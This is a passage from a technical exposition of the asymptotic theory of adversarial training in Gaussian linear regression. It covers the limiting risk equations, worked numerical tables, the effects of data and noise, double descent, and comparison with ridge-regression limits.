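A squared length is a sum of separate terms, so the law of large numbers gives its limit. We can then also minimise over the n rescaled residuals v. The best v comes from shrinking n random numbers towards zero, using the same rule and threshold for each.

The minimum and maximum cannot simply be swapped in the auxiliary problem, because it need not be convex in z and concave in b. The proof relies on the primary problem, where the swap is valid, and carries the swap over to the auxiliary problem in the limit.

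### The theorem

Write ω² for α² + σ². The expression erf(t/√2), which uses the standard error function, is the probability that a standard normal number lies between −t and t. Theorem 3.3 concerns the function

D = δβω²/(2(τ_g + β)) + δβ²ω²/(2τ_g(τ_g + β)) · [erf(τ*/√2) − Mτ*] − α(γ² + β²)/(2τ_h) + γ√(α²β²/τ_h² + V²) − ατ_h/2 + βτ_g/2

where M = γ(τ_g + β)/(δεβω), c is √(2/π) as before, and τ* is the solution of

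M = (β/τ_g)τ* + τ* · erf(τ*/√2) + c · exp(−τ*²/2)

If M is at most c, the term with the square brackets drops out. One maximises D over β, γ and τ_h and minimises it over α and τ_g. The theorem has three parts:

- This problem has a unique solution.
- ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/p converges in probability to the solution's α².
- ‖θ̂‖/√p converges in probability to βτ*ω/(ετ_g), evaluated at the solution.

Corollary 3.4 inserts the two limits into the risk formulas. With ρ = βτ*/(ετ_g), which is the ratio s/ω,

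SR → σ² + α²

AR → (σ² + α²)(1 + 2c · ε_test · ρ + ε_test²ρ²)

D is convex in the two variables being minimised and concave in the other three, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. But the formula shows little of how adversarial training changes the coefficients, and its scalars, apart from α, have no obvious meaning. The optimality condition for θ̂ makes both clearer.

### A ridge penalty that training sets itself

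Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

(1/n) Σ ψᵢxᵢ = λθ̂

ψᵢ = rᵢ + ε‖θ̂‖ · sign(rᵢ)

λ = ε² + ε · mean|r|/‖θ̂‖

where mean|r| is the average absolute residual on the training data. At rᵢ = 0 the loss has a kink, and ψᵢ may be any number between −ε‖θ̂‖ and ε‖θ̂‖. (Here λ is a ridge penalty again, not the weight that traced the unlimited-data frontier. The theorem's γ is also unrelated to the γ of Proposition 3.2.)

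The same condition describes another estimator. Hold λ and ‖θ̂‖ fixed at their final values and minimise

(1/n) Σ (rᵢ²/2 + ε‖θ̂‖|rᵢ|) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The minimiser is again θ̂, so adversarial training is a form of ridge-penalised regression. Its loss adds a multiple of the absolute residual to the usual squared residual, and its penalty λ depends on the fit instead of being set in advance. Doubling all the labels doubles the residuals and the coefficients and leaves λ unchanged.

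Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, derived a more general result, the limiting error of estimators that minimise a convex loss of the residuals plus a convex penalty on the coefficients. Their formula uses four scalars, which correspond to α, β, τ_g and τ_h. The adversarial loss does not have this standard form because its middle term multiplies |r| by ‖θ‖, so the 2020 proof needs its own derivation and a fifth scalar, γ. However, the problem does have the standard form when λ and ‖θ̂‖ are held fixed.

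### Why training fits some examples exactly

From here on, residuals and ψ are divided by √p, so that they have finite limits. Leave one example out of the training set and fit the model to the rest. The residual R on the omitted example is then like any residual on fresh data: normal with mean 0 and variance ω². Putting the example back pulls the fit towards it, and the pull is proportional to ψ, the slope of the example's loss. Its residual becomes

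r = R − κψ

where κ measures how far an example can shift its own prediction. In the limit, κ is the same for every example. Solving for r gives

r = 0 if |R| ≤ κεs

r = sign(R) · (|R| − κεs)/(1 + κ) otherwise

This is soft-thresholding with an extra division by 1 + κ. The model fits an example exactly if its left-out residual was below the threshold κεs. Otherwise, a smaller residual remains. With ordinary least squares the threshold is zero, so every residual shrinks by the same factor and, when δ is above 1, almost none becomes zero.

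This happens because the loss has a kink at zero residual. An attacker can still shift the prediction by ε‖θ̂‖ when the residual is exactly zero, but a small nonzero residual increases the loss further, in proportion to its size. Under an ordinary squared loss, the increase would be proportional only to the residual's square, which is much smaller. It is therefore worth removing small residuals completely.

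### The reduced system

Let a be the average rate at which ψ changes with R, or E[ψ′]. The rate is 1/κ for an example that the model fits exactly and 1/(1 + κ) for any other. The left-hand side of the optimality condition, (1/n)Σψᵢxᵢ, then behaves like a(θ₀ − θ̂) plus random noise with variance E[ψ²]/δ in each entry. The first part is there because errors in the coefficients show up in the residuals. Setting the sum equal to λθ̂ and solving gives

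θ̂ ≈ (aθ₀ + noise)/(a + λ)

So adversarial training returns a shrunken copy of the truth plus a random error, which is nearly at right angles to θ₀ in high dimension. The shrinkage factor is a/(a + λ). Taking lengths, and adding an equation for κ, gives

κ = 1/(δ(a + λ))

α² = (λ²V² + E[ψ²]/δ)/(a + λ)²

s² = (a²V² + E[ψ²]/δ)/(a + λ)²

In the equation for α², the term λ²V² is the error from shrinking θ₀, and E[ψ²]/δ is the error from having limited data. A larger penalty increases the first term's contribution to α² and usually reduces the second's. With unlimited data, only the shrinkage error would remain.

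The averages are integrals over a normal distribution. Write t = κεs/ω for the threshold in standard deviations and F = erf(t/√2) for the share of training examples that the model fits exactly. Then

a = (κ + F)/(κ(1 + κ))

E[ψ²] = ω² · [(1 + κ)²F + (κ² + t²)(1 − F) − ct · exp(−t²/2)]/(κ²(1 + κ)²)

mean|r| = ω · [c · exp(−t²/2) − t(1 − F)]/(1 + κ)

λ = ε² + ε · mean|r|/s

Since ω² is α² + σ², these equations have three real unknowns: α, s and κ. The argument about leaving out an example is only a heuristic, but the equations are exact. Setting the derivatives of D to zero gives the same system, with this translation:

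| Scalar in Theorem 3.3 | Value in the reduced system | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| α | α | Distance of θ̂ from θ₀, divided by √p |
| β | √(δE[ψ²]) | Total pull of the training examples |
| γ | δλs | Pull of the penalty towards zero |
| τ_h | δaα | Pull of the data towards θ₀ |
| τ_g | κβ | Total shift the examples cause in their own predictions |
| τ* | κεs/ω | Threshold for an exact fit, in standard deviations |

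The equation that defines τ* in the theorem turns out to be the formula for the self-set penalty, written in the theorem's variables.

Take σ = V = 1, two examples per coefficient and a training budget of 0.5. Starting from a rough guess, repeated substitution settles within a few rounds at

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| κ | 0.308 |
| λ | 0.660 |
| a | 0.964 |
| α² | 0.421 |
| s² | 0.608 |
| F | 0.080 |

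The model fits 8% of the training examples exactly. The vector θ̂ is about 0.59θ₀ plus an error whose squared length is 0.256p. The standard risk is 1.421, compared with 2.000 for least squares on the same amount of data. The adversarial risk at a test budget of 0.5 is 2.314, compared with 4.096 for least squares.

The penalty in this example depends on the training residuals, which are smaller than the errors on new data. Their average absolute value is 0.64, compared with cω, or 0.95, for the errors on new data. Using the new-data errors in the formula for λ, with s unchanged, would raise the penalty from 0.66 to 0.86. Overfitting therefore weakens the penalty that is meant to reduce it. A ridge penalty that the user sets by hand does not have this feedback.

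### Checking the system against known cases

**No attacker.** At ε = 0 and with δ above 1, the threshold, the penalty and F are all zero. Then a = 1/(1 + κ), and the equation for κ gives κ = 1/(δ − 1). The average E[ψ²] is a²ω², so the error equation becomes α² = (α² + σ²)/δ, or

α² = σ²/(δ − 1)

This is the standard result for least squares. The length is also correct, with s² = V² + α², because least squares adds noise to θ₀ without shrinking it. Javanmard and colleagues obtain the same α from their function D.

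**A vanishing budget with fewer examples than coefficients.** If δ is below 1 and ε tends to zero, F tends to 1 and the penalty behaves like ε². The shrinkage factor tends to δ, and

α² = (1 − δ)V² + σ²δ/(1 − δ)

A separate argument gives the same formula. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit all the training data, and the shortest of them recovers only the part of θ₀ in the span of the n training inputs. On average, this part has a fraction δ of the squared length of θ₀. The missing part contributes (1 − δ)V² to the formula, and the fitted noise contributes the other term. An arbitrarily small budget thus selects the shortest of the perfect fits. In the limiting equations, F stays below 1 for every positive budget, whereas with a finite number of examples the fit can be exact on all of them.

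**Unlimited data.** As δ grows, κ tends to zero and the noise term E[ψ²]/δ disappears. The share of exactly fitted examples also tends to zero, but F/κ does not. It tends to cεs/ω, which gives

a → 1 + cε/A

λ → ε² + cεA

with A = ω/s. The limit is a shrunken copy of the truth, θ₀/(1 + λ/a), and λ/a is the formula for γ in Proposition 3.2, with all the weight on adversarial risk and with ε as the test budget. This is the expected result, since the training loss then matches the adversarial risk.

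The paper's proof of its infinite-data theorem gives a different equation, with 1 − (ε/A)² in the denominator instead of 1 + cε/A. This equation is wrong because it contradicts Proposition 3.2. For σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5, it shrinks θ₀ to 0.42 of its length, but the correct factor, from minimising the adversarial risk, is 0.52. The theorem still holds with the correct equation, because varying the training budget produces every shrinkage factor on the frontier.

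**A budget so large that the coefficients vanish.** When s tends to zero, the penalty λ grows without limit but the product λs tends to cεω, with ω² = σ² + V². The equation for s² then gives the budget at which this happens:

ε = √(π/2) · √(R² + 1/δ)

where R² = V²/(σ² + V²) is again the share of the labels' variance that the inputs explain. At and above this budget, training returns the zero vector. The exact condition that Ribeiro and colleagues proved for a finite training set has the same limit. For σ = V = 1, the threshold is 1.25 with two examples per coefficient and 0.886 with unlimited data. Less data raises it because random inputs correlate with the labels by chance, and the training loss rewards a model for using those correlations. The reduced system divides by s, so it does not apply beyond this point, where α = V and s = 0.

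### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.3 requires independent standard normal inputs, normal noise, and a fixed ratio δ = n/p as n and p grow. The true coefficients θ₀ can be sparse or dense and need no particular distribution. Only their length matters, because the input distribution and the Euclidean attack constraint are the same in every direction. The attack budget stays fixed as p grows. Any positive δ is allowed if the budget is positive, but δ must exceed 1 if the budget is zero, because otherwise least squares has no unique solution and the distance from θ₀ is undefined.

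Javanmard and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to inputs with correlations or unequal variances, but they do not derive the extension. The normality assumption is harder to drop because the min-max theorem applies to matrices with normally distributed entries. In their 2016 paper, though, Thrampoulidis and colleagues mention that the method still works for elliptical distributions and randomly oriented orthogonal matrices. For less symmetric inputs, the supporting evidence comes from simulations and from theorems about other estimators.

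Convergence in probability gives no estimate of how large p must be for the limit to be accurate. The min-max theorem holds in every dimension, but the last steps of the 2020 proof use laws of large numbers without error bounds. For the general class of penalised estimators, the 2016 simulations agreed well with the theory at a few hundred coefficients, and sometimes at a few tens.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) lists seven papers that derive similar limits for other robust linear models under different assumptions about the data. For classifiers, Vilucchio and colleagues proved that the ordinary and robust error rates depend on three numbers: the alignment of the learned coefficients with the true ones, their squared length, and their size in the norm that matches the attack. For a Euclidean attacker, the last two coincide,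 again leaving two numbers to find.

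## How data, noise and training budget move the curve

Solving the limiting equations at many training budgets gives the training curve, and repeating this for other sample ratios and noise levels shows how the curve moves. Javanmard and colleagues plotted such curves and compared them with simulations.

### The simulations

The main plot uses σ = V = 1, p = 1,000 and a test budget of 0.5. For several sample ratios, the researchers ran gradient descent on the training loss at a range of training budgets. The worst attack has a closed form, so they did not need to search for it during training. They then put the trained coefficients into the exact formulas for SR and AR instead of estimating the risks from test examples.

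Three further plots show the standard risk alone. Two show it against the training budget, one for sample ratios below 1 and one for ratios above 1, and the third shows it against p/n. In the simulations for these plots, each true coefficient is a standard normal draw, so V equals 1 in the limit. For the two plots against the budget, the researchers averaged the results over 100 draws of the inputs and the noise.

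They describe the match between theory and simulation in the main plot as "rather close" but don't quantify the gap. The match supports the derivation and suggests that the limit already describes problems with a thousand coefficients, which the theorem alone does not guarantee. But the simulated data come from the same Gaussian model as the theory, so they cannot show what happens with skewed or correlated inputs, noise with frequent extreme values, or labels that depend nonlinearly on the inputs. The simulations also don't test the two risk formulas, because those formulas produced both the curves and the points.

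### A small budget lowers both risks

An appendix to the 2020 paper works out what happens when the training budget is close to zero. Proposition A.1 says that for δ above 1,

SR = δσ²/(δ − 1) − [2cσ³δ^(3/2) / ((δ − 1)² · √(σ² + V²(δ − 1)))] · ε + O(ε²)

where c is √(2/π), as before, and O(ε²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as ε². The first term is the standard risk of least squares. The coefficient of ε is negative whenever there is noise, so at every finite sample ratio above 1, a little adversarial training lowers the standard risk.

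For σ = V = 1, the slope simplifies to −2cδ/(δ − 1)², which is about −3.19 with two examples per coefficient and −0.20 with ten. The slope steepens without limit as δ falls towards 1, because the data then hardly constrain the coefficients in some directions, and a small penalty removes most of the error this causes in least squares.

The proposition can also be derived from the penalty that adversarial training sets for itself. For small ε, this penalty is about ε times the average absolute training residual, divided by the length of the coefficient vector. Putting in the least-squares values gives

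λ ≈ cε · (ω/s) · (δ − 1)/δ

with ω² = σ²δ/(δ − 1) and s² = V² + σ²/(δ − 1). In ridge regression, a small penalty λ changes the standard risk by −2λσ²δ²/(δ − 1)³, plus terms of order λ². Multiplying the two expressions gives the slope in Proposition A.1. The absolute-value term in the adversarial loss also changes how the fit weighs the residuals, but this affects the risk only at order ε².

The sign is negative because shrinking the coefficients adds an error proportional to λ², while the penalty reduces estimation error in proportion to λ. Sabelli finds a similar link to ridge regression when training uses a fresh example at every step. If training converges, the final coefficients solve a ridge problem whose penalty is the value reached at convergence.

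The slope in the preprint's proposition has the correct factor of 2, as the ridge calculation confirms, but the last line of the proof omits it.

A small penalty also shortens the coefficient vector. AR increases with both the vector's length and its distance from θ₀, so AR falls too, whatever the test budget. Both risks therefore fall along the first part of the training curve.

### The curve with two examples per coefficient

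For σ = V = 1, δ = 2 and a test budget of 0.5, the limiting equations give these risks:

| Training budget | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 2.00 | 4.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 1.53 | 2.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.97 |
| 1.26 or more (zero vector) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The slope from Proposition A.1 is accurate only for very small budgets. At a budget of 0.1, it gives a standard risk of 1.68, while the exact value is 1.75. At 0.25, it gives 1.20, which is far too low.

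As the training budget increases to about 0.52, SR falls from 2.00 to its minimum of 1.42, and AR falls from 4.10 to 2.29. Between budgets of about 0.52 and 1.04 there is a true tradeoff, in which AR falls further to 1.97 while SR rises to 1.74. Beyond 1.04 both risks rise until training returns the zero vector, so any larger budget is worse on both risks than a budget of 1.04.

About 85% of the total reduction in AR happens on the first stretch, where SR also falls. The tradeoff is visible between training budgets of 0.5 and 1, but someone who compared only least squares with training at a budget of 1 could miss it, because adversarial training improves both risks in that comparison.

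The training budget that gives the most robust model, 1.04, is more than twice the test budget. With unlimited data the two would be equal, because the training loss would be the adversarial risk. With limited data, the training budget also has to control overfitting. Even when nobody attacks the model and the test budget is zero, the best training budget in this example is 0.52. Overfitting also weakens the penalty, and a larger budget makes up for this.

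Ribeiro and colleagues observed the same kind of mismatch beyond the Gaussian model. Across five sets of experiments, including one on wheat genetics and one that applied random nonlinear transformations to medical data, the training budget that gave the best test results was not always the attacker's budget. A practitioner who expects attacks of a certain size should therefore tune the training budget, for example on attacked validation data, instead of copying the attacker's.

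### When training returns the zero vector

The last row of the table follows from the slope of the training loss at zero. Take a short coefficient vector hv, where v has length 1 and h is small. Its prediction for example i is h(xᵢ·v), and the attacker can move that prediction by εh. To first order in h, the training loss is

(1/n)‖y‖² + (2h/n) · (ε‖y‖₁ − v·Xᵀy)

where X is the table of training inputs, y is the list of labels and ‖y‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The term v·Xᵀy measures how much the short vector improves the fit, and ε‖y‖₁ measures the cost of giving the attacker something to exploit. The best direction for v is that of Xᵀy, for which v·Xᵀy equals ‖Xᵀy‖. Because the loss is convex, zero is the minimum exactly when no direction lowers the loss at first order:

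ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁

This is the condition that Ribeiro and colleagues proved, here for a Euclidean attacker.

To find the limit, note that each label has variance p(σ² + V²), so ‖y‖₁/n is close to c√p · √(σ² + V²). The vector Xᵀy/n is an estimate of θ₀ with random error. Its squared length is close to pV² from θ₀ plus p(σ² + V²)/δ from the error. The ratio therefore tends to

√(π/2) · √(V²/(σ² + V²) + 1/δ)

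This agrees with the reduced system. Even when the labels are pure noise, chance correlations keep the coefficients nonzero until the training budget reaches √(π/2)/√δ, or about 0.89 for δ = 2.

The same calculation shows whether a budget just below this limit is better than the limit itself. The coefficient vector is then short and points along Xᵀy. With R² again standing for V²/(σ² + V²), the cosine of its angle with θ₀ is R/√(R² + 1/δ). Lengthening the vector slightly lowers AR only if the gain in accuracy exceeds the attacker's gain, which requires

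R⁴/(R² + 1/δ) > 2ε_test²/π

With σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, this condition holds when δ is above about 0.93. It holds by a wide margin with two examples per coefficient, which is why AR in the table falls below 2.00 before returning to it.

### More data

Giving the learner more data lowers the curve and moves both of its turning points to smaller budgets. For σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5:

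| Examples per coefficient | Budget with lowest SR | Lowest SR | Budget with lowest AR | Lowest AR | Budget that gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.83 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.89 |

The first stretch of the curve, where both risks fall, shrinks as data accumulate and vanishes with unlimited data, leaving only the tradeoff on the unlimited-data frontier. Javanmard and colleagues' main plot shows the curve approaching this frontier fairly slowly. Going from two to ten examples per coefficient reduces the gap between the lowest adversarial risk and its unlimited-data value from 0.21 to 0.07.

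With ten examples per coefficient, the researchers report that adversarial training begins to raise the standard risk at a budget of about 0.15. The equations give a minimum nearer 0.12, but the curve is so flat there that the standard risk differs by less than 0.001 between the two budgets. Adversarial training has a lower standard risk than least squares up to a budget of about 0.23 and a higher one beyond it, and this threshold matters more for choosing between the methods.

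Whether adversarial training helps or hurts ordinary accuracy depends on the training budget and the amount of data. At a budget of 0.5, it lowers SR from 2.00 to 1.42 with two examples per coefficient, but raises it from 1.11 to 1.25 with ten. The effect reverses at about 4.5 examples per coefficient. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar reversal in neural networks as the training set grew. Regularisation explains the whole reversal in the regression model. The reversal in neural networks may have other causes as well, because their training is not convex and attacks on them can do more than shift a linear prediction.

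### More noise

Noise makes a small training budget more useful and a large one less so. With V = 1 and two examples per coefficient:

| Noise level σ | SR of least squares | Slope of SR at zero budget | Budget that gives zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −3.19 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 8.00 | −16.1 | 1.05 |

As σ grows, the slope steepens faster than the risk rises. The slope divided by the standard risk of least squares is about −1.0 when σ is 0.5 and −2.0 when σ is 2. When there is more noise, least squares fits more of it, so shrinking the coefficients removes more error. The training budget that gives the zero vector falls as σ grows, because the inputs explain a smaller share of the labels' variance.

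In the row without noise, least squares recovers θ₀ exactly when δ is above 1, so there is no estimation error for a penalty to reduce. At small budgets, adversarial training also returns exactly θ₀ instead of shrinking the coefficients. Any change to the coefficients would create residuals on the training examples, and because of the kink in the loss, at these budgets the residuals would raise the training loss more than shorter coefficients would lower it.

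Setting σ = 0 in the reduced system of equations and letting the estimation error tend to zero gives the largest budget for which exact recovery works:

ε² = [c · exp(−t²/2) − t(1 − 1/δ)]/(δt)

where t is the number for which erf(t/√2) = 1/δ. The limit is 0.47 with two examples per coefficient and 0.73 with ten. As δ grows it tends to √(2/π), or 0.80, which is the budget at which the unlimited-data frontier first stops being a single point. As δ falls to 1 it tends to zero.

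Without noise, a range of training budgets gives the same pair of risks. With two examples per coefficient and a test budget of 0.5, SR is 0 and AR is 0.25 for every training budget up to 0.47, and no linear predictor can improve on either. This difference from the noisy case is a reason for caution about equating adversarial training with ridge regression, since any positive ridge penalty would move the coefficients away from θ₀ even without noise.

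### Fewer examples than coefficients

Proposition A.1 does not cover sample ratios below 1, where the curve instead starts at the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly. With σ = V = 1 and one example for every two coefficients, this fit has a standard risk of 2.50, worse than the zero vector's 2.00.

Increasing the budget a little barely changes SR, which is still 2.50 to two decimal places at a budget of 0.25. SR then falls to 2.40 at 0.5, 1.90 at 1 and 1.79 at 1.36, before rising to 2.00 at 1.98, where the coefficients all reach zero. When there are more examples than coefficients, SR instead falls in proportion to the budget at first.

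The flat start comes from the kink in the loss. At a budget of 0.25, the model still fits about 99.8% of the training examples exactly, so the data determine the coefficients almost as completely as before. The estimate changes substantially only when the budget is large enough for the model to leave errors on many examples.

In Javanmard and colleagues' plots for this range, standard risk falls as the budget grows from small to moderate values. It falls more steeply for sample ratios closer to 1 because it starts higher there. At δ = 0.9, the shortest perfect fit has a standard risk of 10.1, since fitting 90 noisy examples with 100 coefficients leaves little freedom to keep the coefficient vector short.

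They conclude that adversarial training improves the standard risk in the overparameterised range. At σ = V = 1, this holds even for budgets so large that training returns the zero vector, but that result depends on the noise. The zero vector has a lower standard risk than the shortest perfect fit only if σ² > (1 − δ)V². With less noise, a large enough budget makes the standard risk worse than that of the shortest perfect fit, because training then discards the useful information about θ₀ that the fit contains.

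Robustness is harder to obtain with only one example for every two coefficients. At a test budget of 0.5, AR falls from about 4.42 at the start to 2.92 at a training budget of 1 and 2.19 at 1.5, and reaches its lowest value, 2.00, only when the coefficients are zero. With so little data, the model's direction is too far from that of θ₀ for its predictions to reduce error by more than attacks increase it. Between budgets of 1.36 and 1.98, the tradeoff is therefore between a somewhat accurate model and one whose coefficients are all zero.

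### The double-descent peak

The last plot holds the training budget fixed and varies p/n, the number of coefficients per example. In many learning problems, error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

Least squares with Gaussian inputs has the peak but not the first descent. Below p/n = 1 its standard risk is σ²/(1 − p/n), which rises from the start and becomes infinite at 1. Beyond that point the shortest perfect fit takes over, and the risk comes down again. Adversarial training makes the peak finite and moves it to the right. The equations give, for σ = V = 1:

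| Training budget | p/n at the peak | SR at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The penalty lowers the peak by limiting the coefficients in directions that the data hardly constrain. These directions cause the peak at p/n = 1, where a perfect fit is barely possible and requires coefficient vectors with very large norms. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) interprets the 2020 result this way and compares the effect to ridge regularisation.

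The shift to the right has to do with how many examples the model fits exactly. At p/n = 1 and a positive budget, a perfect fit would leave the model too exposed to attack, so it leaves errors on many examples and follows the noise less closely. With more coefficients per example, the model can fit the data with a shorter coefficient vector, and it then fits most examples exactly, including their noise. A larger budget delays this to a higher p/n, where a close fit requires a shorter vector and fitting the noise therefore does less harm.

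Javanmard and colleagues describe the moving peak as a shift in the interpolation threshold, the point beyond which a model fits its training data perfectly. But the peak and the threshold are different points in the limiting equations. At the three finite peaks in the table, the model fits only about 70% to 80% of the training examples exactly, and this share rises smoothly on either side.

For a small budget, standard risk on these curves is lowest at the far left, where there are many examples per coefficient. Far to the right, it approaches V² + σ², the risk of the zero vector, because a few examples cannot determine many coefficients. Adding coefficients without limit therefore does not lead to high accuracy in this model, although it can in others.

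The calculation keeps the signal and the noise per coefficient fixed, so a larger p on the horizontal axis means a problem with more relevant inputs and proportionally more noise in its labels. The curve therefore compares problems of different sizes, each with a model that includes every relevant input. Double descent in neural networks usually concerns fitting larger and larger models to the same data, which this curve does not show.

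## Whether adversarial training reaches the best tradeoff

Adversarial training can reach every point on the best tradeoff curve if it has unlimited data. With limited data it falls short, as does every other method trained on the same examples.

### With unlimited data, every frontier point has a matching budget

Javanmard and colleagues state the unlimited-data result as Theorem 3.5. They let n and p tend to infinity with δ fixed, and then let δ tend to infinity. In that limit, for every weight λ ≥ 0 on standard risk, some training budget gives the same SR and AR as the frontier point with that weight.

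Their proof uses the limit of the five-variable function D, but a shorter argument also works. With unlimited data, the training loss at budget ε is the adversarial risk against an attacker with budget ε. Training therefore returns the minimiser of that risk, which is kθ₀ for some k. This k is 1 at ε = 0 and 0 once ε reaches √(π/2) · V/√(σ² + V²). In between, k changes continuously, because the risk is continuous in both k and ε and, when there is noise, has a single minimiser for each ε. So k takes every value from 1 down to 0, including all the values on the frontier.

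The matching budget has an explicit formula. Write γ = 1/k − 1 and A = √(σ² + V²(1 − k)²)/(Vk), as in Proposition 3.2. Setting the derivative of the risk at budget ε to zero gives

ε² + c(A − γ/A)ε − γ = 0

The two roots multiply to −γ, so exactly one of them is positive. Each k between 0 and 1 thus has exactly one budget, which also means that k can only fall as the budget rises. For σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, the matching budgets are:

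| k | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.517 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight λ on standard risk | 4.90 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Training budget | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

In the last column, only adversarial risk counts, so the training loss should be exactly that risk and the training budget must equal the test budget. The 2020 preprint's quadratic for the matching budget doesn't satisfy this condition. It gives 0.42, and training with unlimited data at that budget returns about 0.61θ₀ instead of 0.52θ₀. The mistake comes from the incorrect large-δ equation in the same proof, and the theorem holds without it.

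For the proxy that leaves out the cross term, the matching budget is simply ε_test/√(1 + λ), because adding λ times SR to the proxy has the same effect on the minimiser as dividing ε_test² by 1 + λ. *Robust Linear Regression: Phase-Transitions and Precise Tradeoffs for General Norms* (2023) uses this substitution to trace approximate frontiers for any input covariance and any attack norm. At λ = 1 in the worked case, the formula gives a budget of 0.35, while the exact budget is 0.29.

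### The best tradeoff that n examples allow

The unlimited-data frontier is an unfair benchmark at finite δ. For σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, standard risk on this frontier ranges from 1.000 to 1.233. With two examples per coefficient, no estimator can guarantee a standard risk below 1.414, so none can guarantee reaching any point on the frontier.

The figure of 1.414 follows from a theorem about estimation without attacks. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, studied the same Gaussian regression model. In the proportional limit, ridge regression with the right penalty has the lowest possible worst-case squared distance from θ₀ over all θ₀ of a given length. The proof relies on the inputs having no preferred direction, which makes the best worst-case error over all directions of θ₀ equal to the best average error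 when θ₀ is a random point on the sphere. In high dimension, the coordinates of such a point behave almost like independent normal draws, for which ridge regression is the best estimator.

Dicker considers only the distance from θ₀, which determines the standard risk. Neither Dicker nor Javanmard and colleagues derive a limited-data frontier for both risks, but a short calculation extends Dicker's argument to both.

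Suppose the entries of θ₀ are independent draws from N(0, V²), so that its length is close to V√p. Given the training data, Bayes's rule yields a normal distribution for θ₀ centred on a vector m. This m is the ridge estimate with penalty σ²/(δV²) on the average squared error. Let e = θ₀ − m be the remaining error, and let B be the limit of ‖e‖²/p. For any estimator θ̂,

‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ̂ − m‖² + ‖e‖² − 2(θ̂ − m)·e

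Given the data, e is random with mean zero, whereas θ̂ and m are fixed. The last term therefore averages out, and it tends to zero after division by p. This leaves

SR = σ² + B + ‖θ̂ − m‖²/p

The adversarial risk depends only on SR and the length of θ̂. So the learner faces the unlimited-data problem again, with m in place of the truth and σ² + B in place of the noise. By the same geometric argument as before, the best choices are shrunken copies km. Because m and e are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add up to that of θ₀, so ‖m‖²/p tends to V² − B. The limited-data frontier is

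SR = σ² + B + (V² − B)(1 − k)²

AR = SR + ε_test²(V² − B)k² + 2c · ε_test · √(V² − B) · k · √SR

with k running from 1 down to the value that minimises AR.

To find B, consider a single coefficient. The n examples amount to one measurement of it, blurred by the label noise and by the errors in all the other coefficients. The variance of that measurement is (σ² + B)/δ. Combining it with the prior variance V² in the usual way for normal distributions gives 1/B = 1/V² + δ/(σ² + B), or

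B = V²/(1 + δV²/(σ² + B))

This is a quadratic equation. With q = σ² + (δ − 1)V², its positive solution is

B = ½[√(q² + 4σ²V²) − q]

The single-coefficient argument is a heuristic, but Dicker proves a formula that reduces to the same quadratic. The theorem also shows that the error in the limiting risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n when n/p stays away from 1. Near n = p, the guaranteed rate is much slower, of order n^(−1/8).

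Even without assuming that θ₀ came from a normal distribution, no estimator can beat the frontier for every θ₀ of length V√p. Nearly all normal draws have about that length, so such an estimator would also beat the frontier on normal draws, which the calculation rules out. An estimator can beat the frontier for some particular θ₀, but adversarial training can't, because its limiting risks are the same for all θ₀ of a given length.

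Choosing the optimal ridge penalty requires the signal-to-noise ratio, which a learner rarely knows. Dicker shows that replacing the unknown length of θ₀ with an estimate from the data doesn't increase the error in the limit, as long as the signal isn't extremely weak and the noise variance is known. When n is larger than p, the least-squares residuals provide an estimate of the noise variance.

### How close adversarial training comes

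For δ = 2 and σ = V = 1, the quadratic becomes B² + 2B − 1 = 0, so B = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. At a test budget of 0.5, the limited-data frontier runs from (SR, AR) = (1.414, 2.287) at k = 1 to (1.706, 1.953) at k = 0.294. The next table compares the points already computed for adversarial training with this frontier. Its last column is the cosine of the angle between the trained coefficients and θ₀.

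| Training budget | SR | AR | Lowest AR possible at that SR | Cosine with θ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 2.31 | 2.19 | 0.761 |
| 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 0.733 |

Adversarial training never quite reaches the frontier in this setting. The gap is widest at an attack budget of 0.5, where tuned ridge regression, which is not trained against an attacker, has lower standard and adversarial risk. At larger budgets the gap nearly closes.

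Lack of data raises adversarial risk far more than the choice of method does. With unlimited data, the lowest adversarial risk is 1.76. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 exceeds this by 0.56, and the best estimator with the same standard risk would still have about 78% of that excess. At training budgets of 0.75 and 1, more than 90% of the excess would remain.

The lowest value of each risk, taken separately, gives a similar picture at other sample ratios:

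| Examples per coefficient | Lowest SR, any estimator | Lowest SR, adversarial training | Lowest AR, any estimator | Lowest AR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
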